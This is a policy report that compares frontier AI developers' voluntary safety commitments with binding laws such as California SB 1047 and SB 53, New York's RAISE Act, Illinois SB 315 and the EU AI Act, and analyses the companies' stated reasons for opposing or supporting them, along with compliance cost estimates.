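# Why AI companies resist binding safety rules while endorsing safety in principle

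## What companies have promised and what the laws require

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2023, most have published safety policies and signed public promises to test their models for severe dangers, report what they find and guard the models against theft. Most have also opposed, or tried to weaken, laws that would make similar practices compulsory.

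The best-known frontier developers are American. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google makes Gemini at its Google DeepMind laboratory. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, also train large models. So do Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Leading developers elsewhere include Mistral in France and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

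In this report, a voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to follow a practice, with no legal penalty specified for breaking it. Self-regulation is the broader arrangement in which a company or industry writes and enforces its own rules. A binding rule is a legal duty that a public authority can enforce with penalties. The line between voluntary commitments and binding rules has become less clear since 2025, because several American states attached fines to a document that companies already published voluntarily.

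### The promises

In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

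Two of the eight commitments concern product safety. Companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous behavior (a practice called red-teaming), including hacking ability and help with biological or nuclear weapons. They also promised to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. Two more commitments concern security. Companies promised to protect model weights, the numbers that training produces and a thief would need to copy a model, and to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. The remaining four cover watermarks and similar tools for identifying AI-made content, public reports on what models can do and where they fail, research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

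The July text applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could sign without committing to anything for the products it already sold. In September the White House changed the threshold to each signatory's own most advanced model. It created no mechanism to monitor progress, and Wang and colleagues found the wording too vague to determine whether a company had complied. To score companies, they had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators.

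The signatories also said the promises should last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The Trump administration later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place.

Companies made a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first. Nine had already signed the White House commitments, and the newcomers included xAI, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The central promise, more specific than anything in the 2023 text, was that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a plan for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. It had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below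 them. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy that model.

That last promise is strong, but each company chose its own thresholds and decided whether a model had crossed them. Signatories could also withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

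Before the Seoul summit, Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) and OpenAI a first version of its Preparedness Framework (December 2023). Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in the same month as the summit, and Meta and xAI published theirs by the Paris deadline, xAI's as a draft. The frameworks differ in detail but share a conditional structure. Each company names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model comes close to the threshold, the company applies stronger safeguards before release, or in some cases before further development. Unless a law prevents it, a company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes.

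### The laws

California was the first American state to act, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

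A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must address ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

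With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make materially false statements about whether it is following its own framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, and the law protects employees who work on those risks when they report dangers.

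The California legislature acknowledged in its findings, as reproduced in AGORA, that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after negotiating changes that did not become law until March 27, 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original article with a new one, whose definitions and thresholds match California's almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York a threshold of 100 people and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs,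 but neither figure is in the amended text.

The New York law is stricter than California's in some respects. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules, and makes large developers pay for that office's work. But it lacks protections for whistleblowers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

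Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act uses the same template but adds a yearly compliance audit, which neither California nor New York requires. In the audit, outsiders check whether a company followed the law and its own safety framework. This differs from an independent evaluation, in which outsiders test how dangerous a model is, whatever the company's framework says.

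The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts with a broader class of product, general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. *Article 53* requires every provider of such a model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Some of these duties do not apply to open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and sets no revenue floor.

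*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them using standardized, state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A provider can show compliance by following an approved code of practice or by satisfying the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models |
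|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations (presumption) |
| Revenue floor for the main duties | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | $500 million a year | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
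| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

All three states shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Europe, companies have until August 2, 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

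The maximum European fine is much larger than the state fines. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $300 million. In any of the three states, it would face at most $1 million (0.01% of its revenue) for a first violation. Fines could add up over several violations, and a public lawsuit could harm the company in other ways, but the size of the state fines alone seems unlikely to worry a large developer.

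According to the law firm WSGR, European regulators can also obtain access to a model for evaluation and, in serious cases, ask its provider to withdraw it from the market. WSGR reports that the EU's AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", so it is still unclear how strictly the office will enforce the rules.

### How tightly each arrangement binds

The promises and laws above impose three degrees of obligation on companies: publishing their own plans, being legally answerable for following them, and meeting a standard set by someone else.

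The Seoul commitments asked companies to publish a plan. A company that broke its plan risked embarrassment, but the commitments did not give any authority the power to fine it.

Each of the three state laws makes it a violation for a company to fail to comply with its own framework. The laws prescribe the topics a framework must cover, but the company still decides most of its content. A developer that sets a high threshold for danger and modest safeguards can comply as long as it describes them properly and follows them. It can also change its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Companies therefore have an incentive to promise less, since a framework with more commitments gives the attorney general more to enforce. New York's law limits this discretion slightly by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how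 they handle each topic, while California's requires them only to describe how they approach it.

The EU AI Act comes closest to setting an outside standard. A provider cannot satisfy it just by keeping its own commitments, because the Commission can find its tests or safeguards inadequate. But the Act's phrase "state of the art" is flexible, so how strict the standard is depends largely on the code of practice and on regulators' interpretation.

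### Why the opposition needs explaining

Most frontier developers have at some point opposed laws that would make safety practices mandatory, even though a company that already follows a costly practice should gain when its rivals must follow it too. Suppose a practice costs a company $50 million a year in staff, computing and delayed releases. If the practice is voluntary, a rival can skip it, keep the money and release sooner. A law that requires everyone to follow it adds little to the first company's costs and removes the rival's advantage.

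Not all AI companies have resisted binding safety rules, and some have changed position. Anthropic backed several of these laws, beginning with SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in 2026 and, on the day the Illinois House passed it, published a governance framework designed to match the three state laws, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). By September 2026, OpenAI and other developers were asking for mandatory rules. An explanation that treats the AI industry as a single actor with a fixed view therefore gets much of the record wrong.

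The argument from rivals' costs also depends on assumptions that may be wrong. It assumes that the law requires the same practice the company already follows. A badly drafted bill might require something more expensive or less useful, and fifty slightly different state laws might cost more to follow than one national law. Concern about differing state laws is behind many companies' interest in federal preemption, in which a national law or order displaces state laws on the same subject. The argument also assumes that the law reaches the rivals who matter, including those abroad, and that those rivals were not already following the practice. If every serious competitor has made and kept the same promise, a law does little to even out costs between them.

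Having a safety practice checked may force a company to disclose secrets, expose it to legal risk, and delay its work, even if following the practice does not. A company may also follow a practice today but want the freedom to drop it later if it proves pointless or a competitor pulls ahead. Economists call the value of that freedom "option value", and a binding rule removes much of it even when the rule doesn't change what the company does now.

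Other explanations are less flattering. A company may not be keeping its promise, or it may have made the promise to avert, delay or soften a law, a strategy known as forestalling. In that case, opposing the law serves the same purpose as the promise. Support for a law can also be self-interested. Through regulatory capture, in which an industry influences its rules for its own benefit, a company can end up with a law it is happy to endorse because the law requires little or burdens competitors more.

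## What companies opposed and the reasons they gave

AI companies contested binding rules in the same year they made their first promises. In 2023, while European governments negotiated the AI Act, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against its duties for general-purpose models but avoided opposing them in public. Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha persuaded the French and German governments to oppose those duties too. Companies' opposition in the United States is easier to trace because many of the letters that they and their trade groups wrote to legislators are public.

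| Company | Law or proposal | Position | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | California SB 1047 | Objected | June 2024 |
| Google | California SB 1047 | Opposed unless amended | Summer 2024 |
| Anthropic | California SB 1047 | Offered support if amended, then said benefits "likely" outweighed costs | July 23 and August 21, 2024 |
| OpenAI | California SB 1047 | Opposed | August 21, 2024 |
| xAI (through Elon Musk) | California SB 1047 | Supported | August 2024 |
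| OpenAI | California SB 53 | Asked the state to accept federal or EU schemes as compliance | August 12, 2025 |
| Anthropic | California SB 53 | Supported | September 8, 2025 |
| Meta | California SB 53 | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed | September 2025 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | New York RAISE Act | Trade groups representing them opposed it | 2025 |
| Anthropic | New York RAISE Act | Its policy chief criticized the bill | June 2025 |
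| OpenAI, Google, Meta | Federal preemption | Supported | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Opposed | June 2025 |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | EU code of practice | Signed | Summer 2025 |
| xAI | EU code of practice | Signed the safety and security chapter only | July 2025 |
| Meta | EU code of practice | Refused to sign | July 2025 |

### What SB 1047 would have required

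State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 that May. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that June, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about ten times the computing power of any model then in existence, at a cost above $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The bill barred release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

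A senior officer would have to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and accredited auditors would check it from 2028. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would write guidance and adjust the thresholds. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have to identify their customers.

Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 1047 codified commitments that the largest companies had already made, which was partly true. In Seoul, companies had promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. Under the bill, though, a court could decide whether a risk was unreasonable, whatever threshold the company had chosen. Most of the serious objections to the bill were about letting courts, rather than companies, make that decision.

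### Whether the science was ready

Meta complained that the bill would require companies to meet standards that did not yet exist. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told Wiener in a June 2024 letter that there were no benchmarks for the safety testing the bill contemplated, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes the letter.

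Anthropic (2024) made a more detailed case on July 23, in a letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of its kind and less than a year old. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic argued that a state agency with no experience building frontier models could easily do worse, and that companies would then have to follow the agency's mistakes. It also pointed out that a training run can last months, so a developer can't describe in advance, in reproducible detail, every test it will run at the end.

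This seems a good argument against the bill as it stood in July, but it also supports a flexible law, and Anthropic used it to argue for one. It proposed requiring every developer of a $100 million model to publish a safety protocol, with the contents left to the company. Before any harm occurred, the state could act mainly against companies that failed to publish or follow a protocol, or lied about it. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer was liable. Anthropic promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes the company had proposed.

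Meta's version is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which it had signed only weeks earlier. A company can't keep a model below a risk threshold without some way of measuring the risk. Meta could reply that a company can reasonably try to meet an uncertain standard but shouldn't be sued for missing it. That reply is somewhat persuasive, but it changes the complaint from the state of the science to the penalties.

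### Who should answer for misuse

A coalition of trade associations opposed making developers liable for what other people did with their models. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which the coalition sent to legislators in August, compared a developer to an engine maker. The coalition thought it would be wrong to hold the engine maker liable for an unreasonably dangerous car that someone else built around the engine, if the engine had no defect and its maker did not help design the car.

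Anthropic had already considered a similar case and drawn the opposite conclusion, that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, it wrote, courts rightly don't blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way of preventing the misuse. But an AI developer can, at least in principle, train its model to refuse.

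Anthropic's answer seems stronger for models that a company runs on its own computers, where it can watch for misuse and correct the model. The chamber also exaggerated when it called the liability automatic. The same alert complained about the bill's "reasonable care" standard, which a developer can meet even if someone later causes harm. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports the companies' objections alongside the view of Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organization that co-sponsored the bill. Gandhi thought the industry was unused to responsibility that makers of most other products already bear.

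The coalition had a better case on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can fine-tune such a model, which means training it further, and the developer can't take the weights back. The version of SB 1047 that the Assembly committee examined in June made the original developer responsible for modified copies until someone had added 3 × 10^25 operations of training, nearly a third of the minimum for a covered model.

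The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range. Its analysts cited leaked specifications, which they warned might be unreliable, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words). OpenAI had said that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. By those figures, a user could begin to change the model with about one 65-millionth of the text used to train it.

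Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, asked legislators to allocate responsibility according to each party's ability to cause or reduce harm. That would put more responsibility on the person who removes a model's safeguards. The original developer would still bear some, since only the developer decides whether to release the weights.

### Small companies and open models

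Opponents also argued that the bill would hurt startups. More than 130 founders signed a letter circulated by Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, warning that vague language could "kill California tech". The letter also suggested that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener disputed this, and The Markup explains that the criminal provision concerned lying to the state about a model's design or testing.

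Startups rarely spend $100 million on training one model, so Meta and others argued that the bill would hurt them indirectly. Startups save money by building on free models, and users had downloaded Meta's Llama models more than 300 million times. If the threat of liability led Meta to stop releasing them, small companies would lose a source of free models even though the bill never applied to them.

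The bill could have led Meta to stop releasing its model weights, but it did not require that. By June, the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so a company could publish its weights and still comply. Wiener told Meta that the bill did not cover startups or ban open-source releases. Whether the bill would have deterred Meta depended on how Meta's lawyers judged the remaining risk, which outsiders had no good way to estimate.

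Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese developers took the lead in open models during 2025 anyway. Other causes were therefore enough to produce the outcome Stoica feared, though the bill might still have done harm.

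### Federal rules and competition with China

In the letter of opposition it sent Wiener on August 21, OpenAI (2024) focused on who should regulate and said little about testing or liability. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies employ most of the relevant experts, and that every agency would have fewer of them if states competed to hire them. It added that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken the United States against China, and that engineers and companies might leave California.

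Anthropic agreed that federal rules would be better in theory. But in a letter to Newsom on the same day, Anthropic (2024) said it feared Congress would not act in time, because serious misuse might be possible within one to three years. OpenAI had cited President Biden's executive order and the White House commitments as evidence of federal progress. President Trump rescinded the order five months later, so Anthropic's doubts about relying on federal action look well founded.

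OpenAI also listed three federal bills that it supported. By OpenAI's description, they would have given congressional backing to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and strengthened the AI workforce, but none would have required developers to test models or publish safety plans. OpenAI may sincerely have preferred federal regulation, but its August 2024 letter opposed SB 1047 without proposing changes to it or naming another bill that would have imposed similar binding requirements.

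According to Fortune (2024), Wiener called the prediction that companies would leave California a "tired argument" because the law would apply to any company offering services to Californians, wherever it was based. He also recalled that technology companies had predicted an exodus over the state's 2018 privacy law, and that it hadn't happened.

The argument about China is harder to settle. If the race is close, each week of delay could matter, and a Chinese company that publishes its model's weights can reach American users without dealing with California. But the size of the effect depends on how much the law would slow American developers, and neither OpenAI nor the chamber gave an estimate. Anthropic, which would have had to comply, judged the burden of complying with the amended bill manageable.

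Not all of the companies' staff agreed with them. Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google, in their long letters to lawmakers, said little about the bill's protections for employees who reported dangers.

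### The amendments and the veto

On August 15, 2024, the Assembly's appropriations committee passed the bill with substantial amendments. Wiener had proposed them in response to Anthropic and others, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The amendments eliminated the Frontier Model Division, removed the penalty of perjury and greatly narrowed the state's power to punish a company before any harm occurred.

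Anthropic thought the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. It still worried about the mandatory audits, because a separate state agency could set binding requirements for auditors, and about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. It also disliked the short deadline for reporting incidents, the breadth of the whistleblower protections and the requirement that computing providers identify their customers. It concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but added "we are not certain of this" and stopped short of endorsing it.

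Other opponents hardly changed their positions. The chamber wrote that no amount of fine-tuning could repair the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the added flexibility but still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic design. The concessions nearly satisfied Anthropic but did not win over OpenAI or the trade groups, which suggests that those opponents had objections no redrafting of a state bill could meet.

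The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later reproduced much of the veto message. Newsom argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialized ones might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on a large system's most basic functions, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting.

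He vetoed the bill but rejected the industry's claims that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in addressing national-security risks. He said a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. His main complaint was that the bill left out dangerous small models, which fits poorly with the warnings that it would burden small companies.

### SB 53 and a narrower kind of law

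After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group to recommend an approach. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report emphasized transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on its recommendations.

The legislature then weakened SB 53 further to meet opposition. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it:

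- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- let companies send summaries of risks from internal use to the state in confidence instead of publishing them.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the last major amendments. It still preferred federal regulation but wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". In a letter reproduced by the committee, Anthropic praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and noted that the bill would formalize what it and several rivals already did.

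Much of SB 53 resembles the bill that Anthropic requested in July 2024. Companies decide what goes into their frameworks, and they have 15 days instead of 72 hours to report most incidents. The law creates no Frontier Model Division and doesn't require checks on computing customers. The major omission is liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Anthropic warned Newsom in August 2024 that transparency alone might let companies announce very weak practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53's fines for breaking a framework don't fully solve that problem, because the framework itself can be weak.

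No other frontier developer appears on the committee's list of supporters and opponents. The opposition came from trade groups. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

In a joint letter, those last three groups said that SB 53 should regulate dangerous models no matter who made them. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model, a point the governor's working group had also made. The chamber was now objecting that SB 53 exempted small developers from its main duties, though a year earlier it had warned that SB 1047 would devastate startups.

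The two positions can be compatible if a law defines dangerous models by their capabilities, so that it covers risky small models and exempts harmless large ones. But regulators would then need reliable tests of capability, and Meta said in 2024 that no such benchmarks existed. Thresholds based on computing power and revenue are crude, but a company can know in advance whether it exceeds them. SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend better definitions every year.

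The groups also had narrower objections. They thought a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error, wanted at least 60 days to correct violations, and feared that confidential reports to the state might leak. The law addresses some of these objections by tying the size of the fine to the severity of the violation and allowing companies to redact trade secrets from what they publish. It gives companies no general right to correct a violation before paying a fine.

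### OpenAI's proposal to count other schemes as compliance

In a letter to Newsom on August 12, 2025, OpenAI (2025) took a different approach from its 2024 letter. It asked California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or joined a parallel scheme, such as the EU's code of practice. OpenAI had already done both, so it would have counted as compliant from the first day.

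The case for counting compliance with the European code toward California's requirements is fairly strong. European regulators apply a stricter standard than California's, so a developer that satisfies them would gain little from documenting the same work again for California, and the public perhaps not much more. But some of California's duties have no European substitute, such as reporting incidents to the state's emergency office.

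The agreement with CAISI is a much weaker substitute. OpenAI described it as a commitment to work with the government on evaluating capabilities related to national security. Such an agreement might produce better tests than anything in SB 53, but it is voluntary, and California can't enforce it. If signing one satisfied state law, a company could use it to replace a duty that the state can enforce.

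California adopted a limited version of the idea. SB 53 lets the state's emergency office accept federal laws, regulations or guidance in place of the state's own incident-reporting rules if the federal standard is at least as strict. This reduces duplicate reporting without letting companies choose a weaker standard.

OpenAI gave two familiar arguments for its request. It asked California to exempt small developers to avoid creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", a reference to the state environmental law that made housing much harder to build. But the bill already limited its main duties to larger companies, and the legislature soon raised the threshold. OpenAI also predicted that Chinese companies would ignore state laws and benefit while inconsistent rules slowed their American competitors. That is plausible if the rules are inconsistent.

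### RAISE and the campaign for one national rule

New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It required large developers to publish a safety protocol and to put in place "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of a disaster. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. CCIA, Tech:NYC and the AI Alliance, which between them represent Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, opposed the bill. Jack Clark, head of policy at Anthropic, the developer most favorable to regulation, also criticized it.

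Hochul negotiated changes that cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of those figures. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result while asking for a federal standard.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all supported federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025, and Google also asked for a light federal framework. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed the ban, arguing that ten years was far too long for a technology changing this quickly. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1. In December President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

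The best argument for preemption is that the strictest state can end up setting the rule for the whole country, including for voters who had no say in it. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere and can't easily train one version for New York and another for Texas. If several states impose different tests or definitions, the developer also pays for each set of paperwork, which may not make the model any safer.

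OpenAI cited 1,000 bills moving through state legislatures in 2025, but said only "some subset" might form a harmful patchwork. Bills on hiring software or deepfakes are weak evidence of how burdensome frontier safety laws would be. In June 2025 no state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk.

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the law professor Peter Salib (2025) pointed out that a first law cannot create a patchwork. Later states might copy it, since copying is easier than drafting. If they passed conflicting laws instead, Congress could still intervene. So far the three state laws have mostly fit this prediction, and a developer can meet all their ordinary reporting deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours. The main exception is Illinois's yearly audit, which adds a cost in only one state.

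### Why supporters of regulation oppose each bill

Salib was trying to explain why several legal and policy writers opposed both SB 1047 and RAISE even though they agreed that AI might cause mass-casualty disasters and that targeted regulation was justified. They objected that terms such as "reasonable" were vague, that state enforcers lacked resources, that fines might be too large for small companies and too small for big ones, and that there might be too few auditors.

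Salib accepted that many of these criticisms were correct but thought that rejecting a bill because of them would mean rejecting nearly all legislation. Every law contains some vague terms, every regulator has a limited budget, and any given fine hurts a small company more than a large one. He thought the two bills should be compared with the law likely to pass instead. In his view, the average AI bill was far worse than these two, and the Trump administration was unlikely to accept any federal safety law. Blocking the state bills would therefore probably lead to a worse law or to none.

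Later events only partly confirmed this. SB 1047 failed, but California passed a narrower law a year later, and RAISE survived in a reduced form. People who mainly feared prescriptive enforcement got a law they liked better by waiting, while those who wanted a court to judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough had no law in the meantime and then got a weaker one.

Applying Salib's argument to companies requires some care, because it was aimed at commentators who believed that having no law would be very bad. A company might prefer no law while sincerely wanting its competitors to be careful. If it objects to several bills in a row, it may want a better bill or none at all. Stronger evidence is whether the company names a binding text it would accept, and what it does when legislators move toward that text. Anthropic named one in July 2024, softened its position when legislators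 made some of the changes it had proposed, and supported a similar law in 2025. OpenAI's 2024 letter offered no comparable text, and its 2025 proposal would have let companies satisfy the law through a voluntary agreement.

### The European code of practice

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, after months of drafting with companies and outside experts. The code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies can sign it voluntarily as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties apply whether or not they sign.

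OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all three chapters, though Google warned that the code and the Act might slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the rules harmful to innovation.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act itself. His complaint has some practical basis, because regulators may well use the code as a yardstick when they judge companies that haven't signed, even though a voluntary code can't add to a company's legal duties. Meta's main American competitors faced the same uncertainties and decided that signing was worth it. By staying out, Meta kept the freedom to defend its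 own methods, but it has to prove to the Commission that they are good enough.

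## The cost of being checked

A company that already runs every safety test it has promised could still lose discretion when a law makes the tests compulsory. While the commitment is voluntary, the company decides how to record the tests, who may read the results and what to do if a test is a week late. A binding rule may require it to prove to an outsider that it ran the tests, and can make the late test a violation.

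Published estimates of the cost of being checked mostly cover staff time and fees. For a large developer, these probably matter less than leaks, delays, lawsuits or being wrongly found in breach.

### Staff, paperwork and fees

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives a fairly detailed estimate of what compliance would cost for frontier models under the most burdensome proposal then being considered. That proposal, a draft article from the European Parliament, would have involved independent experts in evaluating models. The Future Society is a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules than European negotiators were considering at the time.

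The Future Society estimated that compliance would cost about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the three American state laws. That is 0.07% of the total investment in the model, which it put at about €2 billion. The estimate included €644,000 for five extra staff to evaluate the model for a little over five months, €410,000 for an external evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computing power, compliance's share of the investment rose to 1.34%, because much of the cost is fixed.

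The cost estimate for external evaluation is the least certain. Academics and nonprofits did most of this work in 2023, so there was no real market price, and The Future Society relied on experts and on costs in comparable industries. It also used salaries and chip prices from the GPT-4 era. But even if compliance cost ten times as much, it would still be less than 1% of the investment in the largest model.

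Under President Biden's executive order on AI, the U.S. Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, across at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculated that this would be 333 hours per company if there were 15. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA all told the department that its estimate was far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, suggested a yearly cost of $570,000 to $815,500.

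Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, also asked three chatbots to estimate the hours one company would need in its first year. Claude's answer was 1,140 hours, Grok's 380 and ChatGPT's 280. Rinehart concluded that official estimates tend to be too low, but the chatbots' answers hardly support that for this rule, since one was below the government's estimate and another was close to it. A 2018 Government Accountability Office review, which Rinehart cites, is better evidence that such estimates are unreliable. It found one federal estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

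Small companies have more reason to worry about fixed costs. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) cites an EU impact assessment in which an AI product that cost €170,000 to develop would cost €29,277 a year to keep compliant, about 17% of the development cost, and argues that this estimate is too low. That cost could put a startup out of business. But the three state laws exempt companies that small from their main duties.

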